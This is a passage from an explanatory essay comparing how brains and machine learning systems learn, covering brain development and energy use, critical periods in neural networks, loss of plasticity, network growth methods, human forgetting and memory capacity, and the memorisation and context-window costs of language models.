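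The surplus of synapses explains only part of this peak. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* finds that each synapse uses roughly the same energy throughout development, except in human children. Between the ages of about 3 and 15, synapses in parts of their cortex can use two to three times the usual amount. Some of the extra energy may go to learning and some to growth, but the measurements can't separate the two.

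### Why the body waits

Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined brain scans from birth to adulthood to calculate how much glucose the brain uses, then compared that with the whole body's energy needs.

| Brain's share of the body's energy | At birth | At the childhood peak |
|---|---|---|
| Of resting energy use, boys | 52.5% | 66.3% |
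| Of resting energy use, girls | 59.8% | 65.0% |
| Of total daily needs, boys | 35.4% | 43.3% |
| Of total daily needs, girls | 38.7% | 43.8% |

Older estimates showed the brain's share of the body's resting energy use falling steadily from birth. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* cites 87% for newborns and 44% for five-year-olds. Newer figures put the peak at about age four or five, when children's bodies grow most slowly. As the brain's demand then falls, growth speeds up in proportion until puberty. Kuzawa and colleagues take this as support for the idea that humans evolved to grow slowly because the body couldn't supply enough energy for a growing brain and a fast-growing body at once.

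The explanation is plausible, though two curves moving in opposite directions don't prove that one causes the other. It makes a long childhood another of Bostrom and Sandberg's changed tradeoffs. But it explains why the body stays small, not why learning is slow, because the brain is most active at the age when the body has almost stopped growing.

### A clock inside the neuron

Human neurons mature slowly even outside a human brain. Biologists can grow neurons from stem cells and transplant them into the brains of mice. According to Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues (2024), in *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation*, mouse neurons transplanted this way take four weeks to develop adult shapes and connections, while human neurons take nine months. Because the surroundings are the same, something inside the cell must set the pace.

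Metabolism sets part of this clock. *Mitochondria metabolism sets the species-specific tempo of neuronal development* (Iwata, Casimir and colleagues, 2023) found that mitochondria mature in three to four weeks in mouse neurons and in several months in human neurons. Two weeks after the cells formed, mouse neurons could consume more than ten times as much oxygen as human neurons. Raising mitochondrial activity in human neurons made them grow complex branches and working synapses weeks early. Slowing the mitochondria in mouse neurons delayed the cells' development.

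Another part lies in how the cell controls its genes. Ciceri and colleagues found that young human neurons contain many proteins that keep the genes of mature neurons inactive, and that these proteins disappear gradually. They disabled 21 of the genes involved, one at a time, and in 12 cases the neurons became more active than untreated cells of the same age. Briefly blocking some of the proteins in the dividing cells that produce neurons also made the resulting neurons mature quickly. *Combined small-molecule treatment accelerates maturation of human pluripotent stem cell-derived neurons* describes a mixture of drugs that also speeds up the maturation of human neurons, partly by acting on this kind of gene control.

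These results suggest that evolution has kept maturation slow. Human neurons can mature faster, so their pace isn't a hard physical limit like the speed of a spike along a thin axon. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that delayed maturation was far riskier for our ancestors than it is now, since a child who takes longer to grow up is more likely to die before adulthood. Evolution could have changed this risky trait, so the trait probably brought some benefit.

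Slow maturation may have benefited humans by producing a better neuron. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* mentions that transplanted human neurons grow their branches more slowly than chimpanzee neurons at first, but end up with more complex ones. A machine would gain nothing by copying this slow growth, because its owner can buy finished hardware. Slow maturation would matter more for machines if immaturity improved what the brain learns, but nobody has tested this by speeding up neuron maturation in a learning child or animal. Iwata and colleagues suggest that their methods could eventually make such tests possible.

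### Learning more by taking in less

The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children learn language better than adults because they take in less of it. An adult who hears a ten-word sentence can remember most of it and look for patterns anywhere in it. Ten words form 45 pairs, and most of the apparent links between them are accidental. A child who retains only three words has three pairs to consider, and neighbouring words are the most likely to belong together. By this account, the child learns the basic rules from small pieces, while the adult remembers whole phrases without working out how their parts fit together.

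In 1993 Jeffrey Elman seemed to confirm the idea with an artificial neural network that read sentences from a toy language one word at a time and tried to predict the next word. To do this well, it had to track grammatical relations between words that were far apart. In "the dogs that the cat chases run", for example, "run" agrees with "dogs" and not with the nearer "cat". The network failed when Elman trained it on complex sentences from the start. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences, and also when he used the full language throughout but wiped the network's memory every few words, lengthening the interval as training went on. Psychologists came to call this result "the importance of starting small".

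Douglas Rohde and David Plaut couldn't reproduce the benefit in 1999. Their networks learned similar languages at least as well when trained on the full complexity from the start. The advantage of starting with the full language grew when they made the sentences more like English by adding rules about which nouns plausibly go with which verbs. Rohde and Plaut argued that such a network learns short-range patterns first anyway, so there is no need to withhold the long-range ones. They also suspected that Elman had started his network with random weights so close to zero that it could hardly begin to learn. If they were right, starting small made up for poor initial weights, and Elman's result is little evidence that it would help a network with good ones.

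### Language models with a child's memory

Transformers reopened the question because they have no built-in preference for recent words and can look back at any word in their context window as easily as at the last one. Many researchers have since tried giving small language models easy text first in BabyLM, a contest that limits training to about as many words as a child hears. *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* (Thamma and Heilbron, 2025) reports that these attempts brought no consistent benefit. Limiting the models' memory has worked better than giving them easy text first.

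*Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition* (Mita, Yoshida and Oseki, 2025) describes training a small model with a working memory that grew. People's working memory improves quickly in early childhood and reaches its adult level at around 15. To imitate this, the researchers penalised the model for attending to distant words and shrank the penalty by 40% after each pass through the data. The model trained on five million words that adults had spoken to children. It then had to choose the grammatical sentence in each of thousands of pairs, where guessing scores 50%.

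| Memory during training | Trained on speech to children | Trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| Fixed limit | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Limit relaxed at a steady rate | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Limit relaxed quickly at first | 62.2% | 59.1% |

The growing memory clearly raised the average score with the same amount of text, but its effect varied widely across grammar tests. After training on speech to children, the score for words such as "any" and "ever", which fit only some kinds of sentence, rose from 54% to 85%. On sentences that leave out a repeated word, it fell from 73% to 43%, which is worse than guessing. Every version scored about 50% on agreement between subject and verb, the skill for which Elman's network supposedly had to start small. The models were still poor learners of grammar, so a growing memory may not help a better learner.

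Thamma and Heilbron tested a language model whose memory fades and never improves. Each word's influence shrank with distance, as in human forgetting. When the fading started with the very last word, the model learned slightly worse and made spelling mistakes, because it lost track of the beginnings of words while writing the ends. When it could remember the last three to seven words perfectly, it did better than a model with no fading. Its grammar score was 1 point higher after training on 10 million words and 2.3 points higher after 100 million.

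These gains are small but fairly trustworthy, since the researchers trained ten pairs of models that differed only in their memory. The improvement in predicting text was about as large as the difference made by changing the random starting weights. It came from a permanent memory limit, whereas Mita and colleagues found almost no benefit from theirs. Both experiments therefore suggest that some limit can help, but they differ on whether memory has to grow.

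Thamma and Heilbron's simplest explanation is that most connections in language are between words close together. A fading memory builds this in, so the model doesn't have to learn it from examples, as a model with unlimited memory does. They expect the benefit to shrink for models trained on billions or trillions of words, which have plenty of examples to learn from. If so, immaturity does save some data when data is scarce, but the saving comes from the focus on nearby words. A developer can build that focus into a full-size network from the start, without a period of slow maturation.

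### Critical periods without biology

A machine that skips maturation may still have critical periods. Achille and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs, and blurred every picture early in training to imitate a cataract. They then removed the blur and continued for 160 more passes, so that it trained on as many sharp pictures as a network never given blurred ones. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was up to three times as high, and more training didn't repair the damage.

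The blur's timing mattered as well as its length. A 40-pass blur did the most harm around the 30th pass, when learning was fastest, and little or none later on. The curve of harm against timing looks much like one from experiments in which researchers covered one eye in kittens of different ages.

The damage also depended on what the network learned from the early pictures. Turning them upside down caused no lasting harm, just as adult humans can adapt to goggles that invert their vision. Blurring the pictures did more damage than replacing them with pure noise, because the network wrongly learned from blurred pictures that the world has no fine detail, and learned nothing about the world from noise. Similarly, animals raised in the dark keep their critical period for longer.

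Achille and colleagues then measured how strongly the network's output depended on its connections. This dependence rose steeply and later fell, even though accuracy kept improving slightly. Synapses in the cortex similarly multiply and then decline. After the dependence fell, the network could no longer shift it from one layer to another. The researchers suggest that the brain, too, may lose synapses because it has already settled on a solution. The usual explanation is the reverse, that the brain becomes less flexible because it loses synapses.

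*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found much of the same behaviour in networks simple enough to analyse fully with mathematics, and showed that it depends on the network's depth and the structure of the data. Critical periods therefore don't require biology. The problem is easier to avoid in a machine than in a child, because a developer can check the early data and restart training if they were flawed, though this wastes the computation already done. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes a way to detect when the sensitive stage of training ends, so that developers can use some computationally intensive techniques only while they help.

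### Learning a second language late

Language is the best-known human case, and machines behave differently here. In 2018, Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker published the largest study, which used an online grammar quiz that about 670,000 English speakers had taken. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays nearly constant until age 17.4 and then declines. People still had to begin by about 10 to 12 to reach a native speaker's level, because learning a grammar fully takes many years and later starters' ability declines before they finish.

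The quiz didn't track anyone's learning over time, so the researchers inferred the decline from the scores of people who had started at different ages. In 2022 Frans van der Slik and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a steady decline fitted some groups of learners better than a sudden drop. At 17 or 18, many people also leave school, find jobs and have less time for a new language, so the decline may be due as much to how adults live as to their brains.

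Language models don't have jobs or maturing brains. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained some models on German or Finnish and then on English, with 600 million tokens of each language. They trained others on both languages from the start. People learn a language better when they start early, but the models that started English late did as well as those trained on both languages together, or slightly better. This remained true when the researchers made the first stage eight times as long.

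The models also forgot their first language almost completely once they were no longer trained on it. People who emigrate as adults rarely forget theirs, although children can. A study of adults who had been adopted from Korea to France as children, some at the age of eight, found that they no longer recognised Korean.

Constantinescu and colleagues made the models more humanlike by adding a penalty, after the models had learned their first language, for changing the parameters that language relied on. The models then kept more of their first language but learned English much worse. A stronger penalty preserved more of the first language but further limited how well the models learned English. Longer training didn't help, because English stopped improving at a level that depended on the penalty.

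This suggests that becoming less flexible at the end of a critical period lets a brain keep what it knows without constantly practising it, although later learning gets harder. A machine can instead interleave old material with new. The models that continued to see their first language kept it even without the penalty.

Networks recover from a late second language but not from early blur. Constantinescu and colleagues suspect that size matters, because the earlier networks that lost their ability to adapt were tiny, while modern language models may have capacity to spare. The type of early experience probably matters too. Much of what a model learns from German also applies to English, whereas a network trained on blurred pictures learns something false about sharp ones.

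### Networks that stop learning

A machine that kept learning for years could face a different kind of ageing. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. They measured only how well it learned the current task, so forgetting the old ones didn't count against it. In one setting, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, which is about as well as a network without any hidden layers does.

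Over such a long sequence, more and more units stop responding to any input, and many weights grow so large that ordinary adjustments barely change what the network does. The researchers kept the network flexible by continually giving new random weights to a few of its least useful units, which takes very little extra computation. The method resembles a brain that keeps pruning old synapses and growing new ones.

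Most language models don't train on thousands of unrelated tasks in sequence, so they may never reach this point. If one did, its owner could go back to a copy saved earlier in training, which no person can do. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that a learner without biology keeps its initial flexibility.

### What a full-size start saves

A developer can create a network of any size in minutes by filling memory with random numbers. A child needs about six years to grow a brain of adult volume and much longer to finish wiring it. Skipping this growth saves time, but less than twenty years, because children learn while their brains develop. This saving also can't be added to the one from fast signals, because the calculation that 10,000 chips could do a lifetime's learning in three days already assumes that all of them work at full capacity from the first second.

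Starting with a full-size network doesn't by itself reduce the data needed compared with a human childhood. The experiments with limited memory suggest that it might require slightly more data, unless the developer builds in a preference for nearby words. It also wastes computation early in training, because every example passes through all the parameters when the network has learned almost nothing.

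### When growing a network saves computation

A network trained at half its final size for the first half of its examples needs 75% as much computation as one trained at full size throughout. This is a real saving only if the small network learns nearly as much from those examples as the large one would have.

The Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of when it does. The table compares a network of 7 billion parameters with one of 70 billion, using the corrected constants.

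| Tokens the small network sees | Tokens the large one needs for the same error | Computation of the large one, relative to the small |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 7.7 billion | 5.5 times |
| 140 billion | 41 billion | 2.9 times |
| 1.4 trillion | 140 billion | about equal |

Early on, most of the error comes from a lack of data, which affects both networks alike, so the small one reaches the same point with far less computation. Later its size holds it back and the advantage disappears. Growing therefore pays if the developer starts small and enlarges the network well before the small one has run out of room. It also uses more data than a full-size start, according to this calculation, so it suits developers who have plenty of text and not enough chips. (The law describes finished training runs, and applying it to the middle of one is only an approximation.)

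The network must also keep what it has learned when it grows. Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens showed one way to do this in their 2015 paper *Net2Net*. They copied a unit and divided its outgoing weight between the two copies, so that a weight of 0.6 became two of 0.3 and the output didn't change. They then added a little random noise so that the copies could learn different things.

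Du and colleagues (2024), in *Stacking Your Transformers*, trained a shallow language model briefly and stacked copies of its layers to make a deeper one with 7 billion parameters. This model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the error that ordinary training reached with 300 billion. The method saved data as well as computation, which is better than the calculation above would suggest, but a factor of about 1.5 is only 0.2 orders of magnitude.

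Children have the most synapses when they know very little, and their brains prune them later, so a child's brain doesn't economise in this way. The closest equivalent in a machine is to train a large network and delete the parameters that turn out not to matter. The finished network is cheaper to run, but the developer has already paid to train the large one.

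## Would a learner that forgot nothing learn better?

A machine can keep an exact copy of everything it receives, while people forget much of what they learn and have to study it again. A perfect memory may still not be an easy improvement on the brain. Some neuroscientists think forgetting helps a learner find general rules, and a learner needs extra computation to use a complete record.

### How quickly people forget

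The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus made the first careful measurements of forgetting around 1880, with himself as the only subject. He memorized rows of 13 nonsense syllables, waited, and then learned them again. He calculated the savings, which is the share of the original effort he was spared the second time. If a row takes 25 repetitions at first and 20 the next day, the savings are 20%.

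Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*. Dros, who was 22, spent about 70 hours learning and relearning 69 lists. The last column of the table applies his savings to a lesson that took 100 minutes to learn.

| Time since learning | Savings, Ebbinghaus | Savings, Dros | Minutes to relearn, at Dros's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% | 53 |
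| 1 hour | 44% | 37% | 63 |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% | 72 |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% | 68 |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% | 77 |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% | 83 |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% | 96 |

Both men lost more in the first hour than in the following month. Dros did slightly better after a day than after nine hours, and Murre and Dros think the curve probably jumps at around 24 hours, which some researchers attribute to sleep. Dros's savings at 31 days may be too low, because he learned all the lists for that interval early in the experiment, when he was faster. Correcting for this raises the figure to 14%. Two people in an earlier German replication had savings of 20% and 26% after a month.

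Suppose someone needs the 100-minute lesson again after a month. With savings of 20%, relearning takes 80 minutes, so forgetting raises the total from 100 minutes to 180. If they relearned it every month for a year, at 80 minutes each time, the total would be 1,060 minutes, more than ten times what a learner who forgot nothing would need.

That is too pessimistic, because each relearning makes the memory last longer. When Ebbinghaus relearned lists of 12 nonsense syllables every day, the repetitions he needed fell from 16.5 on the first day to 2.5 on the sixth. He used about 45 repetitions in all, nearly three times as many as he would have needed without forgetting. Nonsense syllables are also close to the worst case, since they have no connection to anything the learner already knows.

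A learner that forgets what it read can study the book again if it still has it, which takes time and computation but no new data. If it forgets an experience that can't be repeated, such as a conversation or an accident, it loses the data.

### Never stored, out of reach or lost

A person who can't answer a question may never have stored the answer, may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it, or may have lost it. Preventing loss would not fix the first two problems.

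Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Forgetting* uses the term "encoding failure" for the failure to store something in memory. *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* describes a case in which an experimenter asked pedestrians for directions. People carrying a door then walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and another person behind the door took the experimenter's place. About half the pedestrians carried on talking without noticing, although they had just been looking at the first person.

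Easier tests can reveal memories that a person fails to retrieve. According to Willingham (2015), students lost about 28% of what they had learned at school when tested on recalling facts, such as the years of the Gilded Age. When they only needed to recognise the right answer, the average loss across 52 experiments was 16%. In *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment*, unfamiliar objects that people could hardly recall still influenced their judgements about three weeks later.

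Savings can also detect such hidden memories, because someone who can't recall a row may still relearn it quickly. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, proved mathematically that savings don't depend on how strongly the learner first stored the material. But low savings don't prove that a memory is gone, since it may survive in a form that doesn't speed up relearning.

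### How much people keep

People can remember a surprising amount from a single look. In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008) showed people pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each over five and a half hours, then showed them pairs of pictures and asked which one they had seen. Guessing would have scored 50%. People chose correctly 92.5% of the time when the other picture showed a new kind of object, 87.6% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose.

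To convert these scores into bits, the researchers assumed that the brain labels each picture with a random code and makes a mistake when two pictures share a code. The first score requires 13.8 bits per picture, and the finer distinctions add 4 more. The total for all 2,500 pictures is 44,500 bits, or about 6 bits per second of viewing.

The codes measure how many pictures a person can tell apart, not how much of each picture the brain stores. Brady and colleagues warn that the codes don't reveal the true capacity of visual memory. The result also depends on familiar objects. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* describes later work by Shoval, Gronau and Makovski, who tested whether the large capacity comes from the pictures themselves or from what they mean.

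The random codes come from Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), which estimated that an adult's memory holds about a billion bits. Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) explains how Landauer reached that estimate.

1. Landauer collected experiments in which people had read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words or music, and had taken a test minutes or days later.
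2. He used sensitive tests, such as multiple choice, in which even a vague memory helps.
3. He often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to remove what an intelligent person could guess.
4. He converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

Landauer estimated that people store close to 2 bits per second, whatever the material. At this rate, someone who is awake for two-thirds of a billion seconds would store 1.3 billion bits, or about 170 megabytes. He got similar totals when he allowed for the rate of forgetting, and when he separately estimated how much people must know to do what they do.

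Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten, and notes that it excludes skills such as riding a bicycle. The estimate is well below the limit of about a gigabyte that Zheng and Meister's rate implies.

Knowing a language takes up little of this total. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate that an adult English speaker has learned between 0.8 million and 41 million bits about the language, with a best estimate of 12.5 million. Almost all of those 12.5 million bits are about what words mean, and even the upper estimate for grammar is under 1,400 bits.

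Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads 200 million tokens by adulthood. At four characters per token and 1 bit per character, that is roughly 800 million bits, or 64 times what Mollica and Piantadosi think a person has to know to speak English. So someone could forget every sentence they had ever heard and still speak English fluently.

Lack of space probably isn't why people forget. Kavli Foundation's *Memory Capacity of the Brain is 10 Times More Than Previously Thought* describes measurements suggesting that synapses in the hippocampus come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough for each synapse to store 4.7 bits. If all 1e14 synapses in a brain could independently store that much, they would hold 4.7e14 bits, nearly 500,000 times Landauer's total. Many synapses may duplicate each other or do something other than store memories, but this leaves a wide margin. Landauer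 speculated that the spare capacity lets people retrieve facts so flexibly.

### Four things at once

Working memory is far more limited than long-term memory. Cowan (2010), in *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the limit for young adults at three to five meaningful items, or chunks. Without rehearsal the items last only about 15 to 20 seconds, according to *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*.

What counts as an item depends on what a person already knows. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks to someone who recognises each group. The limit also varies with the material, from about eight digits or six words to one or two shaded cubes. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compare a model with four units to one with seven, so the exact number is still disputed.

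*One Minute Every Moment* gives a much higher estimate of at least 2,000 bits, based on a memory champion who memorised 630 digits in five minutes. But memory champions usually attach what they memorise to places or stories they know well, which stores it in long-term memory. The champion memorised about 7 bits per second, an ordinary rate for such tasks in Zheng and Meister's collection.

A small working memory makes some rules hard to discover. A person holding four items in mind has only six pairs to compare, so they can miss a connection between two facts because they never think of both together. Writing helps because a page keeps more facts in view, but the reader still has to find the two that belong together.

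### Does forgetting help a learner generalise?

In a 2017 review, *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued that memory exists to guide decisions, not to preserve the past. In their view, forgetting helps by removing outdated information and by preventing a learner from overfitting to the accidental details of past events.

They also pointed out that the brain seems to forget actively. New neurons keep forming in the hippocampus of adult mice, and they disturb the connections that store older memories. In experiments in Frankland's laboratory, mice with more new neurons forgot more, but also adapted more easily when the researchers moved the goal of a maze the mice had already learned.

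A bus journey shows why forgetting can help. Suppose the journey takes 10 minutes on each of 100 days, until roadworks increase it to 20. Ten days later, a traveller who averages every journey expects the next to take

(100 × 10 + 10 × 20) ÷ 110 ≈ 10.9 minutes,

while one who remembers only the last ten days correctly expects 20. But a traveller with a complete record could also average only the last ten days, and could return to the old figure as soon as the roadworks ended. Forgetting beats a complete record only when the learner can't tell which memories to ignore, or when working this out takes too much effort.

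A learner can also limit overfitting without forgetting. It can keep every detail and still prefer simple rules, and weight decay helps artificial networks do this without deleting any examples. In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that generalising well can even require memorising single examples. If a collection of bird photographs contains only one picture of a rare species, a learner that discards it as an accident won't recognise the next bird of that species.

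The best natural experiment comes from people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can say what they did on almost any date going back decades. A 2016 study led by Aurora LePort found that they remembered the previous week in about as much detail as other people did but kept the details much longer, so they are fairly close to ordinary learners who forget less.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory don't learn other things unusually well. In 2012 LePort and colleagues gave 11 of them standard laboratory memory tests, and they did about as well as anyone else on most of the tests. The first person scientists described with the condition had found it hard to memorise facts for school.

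Their memories aren't exact recordings either. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues compared 20 of them with 38 other people. After studying lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", both groups were about equally likely to remember a related word that hadn't been on the list, such as "sleep". Misleading descriptions of photographs also altered the memories of both groups.

This evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. Remembering more of their lives hasn't made these people better learners in general. If forgetting were essential, we might expect them to have trouble generalising, but they don't obviously do so. The groups were small, and many people with the condition obsessively go over dates and events, which may be why they remember more. Nobody has found a person who forgets nothing they study.

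### What a language model stores

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a language model can memorise by training models on random data. Random data contains no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. As the researchers added data, the amount the models memorised rose to about 3.6 bits per parameter and then stopped rising.

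Models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more text than that, they memorised less as they began to generalise. This gives some support to Richards and Frankland, because it suggests that a shortage of space can push a learner towards general rules. If the brain has as much spare capacity as the count of synapses implies, it would need some other pressure to generalise, and forgetting could provide it.

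*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a lower capacity, about 0.8 bits per parameter, in a family of transformers trained on random labels. Capacity also depends on repetition. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites a finding that models stored 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. The models therefore needed ten times as many exposures to store twice as much, whereas Brady's volunteers remembered most pictures after one look.

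At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters, like DeepMind's Chinchilla, could hold 2.5e11 bits. That is about 250 times Landauer's estimate for a person, but less than 5% of the 5.6e12 bits in Chinchilla's training text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

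A large language model therefore loses most of what it reads, much as a person does, but its developer still has the text and can show it to the model again. Even with this perfect record, language models need far more text than people do, so forgetting can't be the main reason learners need so much data.

### A month of language in view

A language model can also consult the text in its context window word for word, and several leading models accept a million tokens at once. At Patel's rate of 200 million tokens in about 18 years, a young person hears and reads roughly that much language in a month.

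Comparing a context window of a million tokens with a working memory of four chunks exaggerates the difference, because one chunk can stand for a great deal of knowledge, as a novel's title does for someone who knows the book well. The context window is less like working memory than like a transcript that the model can look through while it works.

A model that has the transcript may still fail to find what it needs. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues found that several models used information at the beginning or end of a long text better than information in the middle. NoLiMa, a test published in 2025 by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, uses questions that share no important words with the passage containing the answer. For example, the model has to name the character who has been to Dresden, but the text mentions only that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in that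 city. GPT-4o scored 99% on short texts but 70% on texts of 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models fell below half their short-text scores.

Newer models are much better at this. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test of finding particular passages among similar ones in a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for its earlier Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 still missed about a quarter even though every word was available, so models, like people, can fail to retrieve something they haven't lost.

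Some limits on access to earlier words can even help a model learn, as Thamma and Heilbron found when they trained transformers with a fading memory on limited text. But the fading, which was supposed to make the models more humanlike, made them worse at predicting how long people take to read each word, so the result is little evidence of why human memory fades. The fading limited what the models could see while they learned, but they still stored what they had learned in their parameters as usual. A developer who wanted the benefit could limit access to earlier words and still keep all the text.

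### What a perfect record costs to use

A lifetime of language, at 200 million tokens of about four bytes each, takes up only 800 megabytes. Using all of it is much more demanding than storing it, because a transformer with standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one.

Chinchilla's dimensions give an idea of the cost. The network has 80 layers, each of which represents a token with 8,192 numbers. Comparing a new token with an earlier one and taking in what it finds there costs about 4 FLOP for each of these numbers in each layer, or

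4 × 80 × 8,192 ≈ 2.6 million FLOP.

Passing the new token through the parameters takes 2 FLOP per parameter, or 1.4e11 FLOP in total, however long the text is. Chinchilla itself could process only about 2,000 tokens at a time, so the table shows what a network of the same shape would need with a longer memory.

| Earlier tokens in view | FLOP for attention, per new token | Compared with the cost of the parameters |
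|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6e9 | 2% |
| 53,000 | 1.4e11 | equal |
| 1 million | 2.6e12 | 19 times |
| 200 million | 5.2e14 | 3,700 times |

Reading 200 million tokens in order, with all the earlier ones always in view, would take about 5e22 FLOP for attention alone. This is nearly 1,900 times the computation the parameters take for the same text, but only about 5% of a person's lifetime learning compute. A machine could therefore keep a perfect memory of the words of one childhood. However, attention computation grows with the square of the length, so ten times as much experience would take 100 times as much computation, or 5e24 FLOP. A memory that also covered everything a child sees would be far longer than that.

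Developers can avoid most of this computation by searching the record instead of attending to all of it. In an alphabetical index of 200 million entries, a computer can find any entry in about 28 steps, because each step halves the number left to check. But an index of words won't list a passage under "Dresden" if the passage mentions only the opera house. Systems that search by meaning can find such links, though they may miss connections that nobody anticipated when building the index.

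A complete record saves the most data when an experience is rare and its importance becomes clear only later. A doctor who sees a puzzling case once may not know which details matter until a similar case appears ten years later. With an exact record, the doctor could still use every detail of the first case as an example. The saving is smaller for common experiences, because new examples keep replacing the forgotten ones.

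Even then, a record reduces the amount of new data a learner needs only if the learner goes back and learns more from it. Kim and colleagues estimated that a learner could manage with a fifth as much data, but they assumed unlimited computation and a better training method. Perfect storage alone probably gives a smaller reduction for ordinary text.
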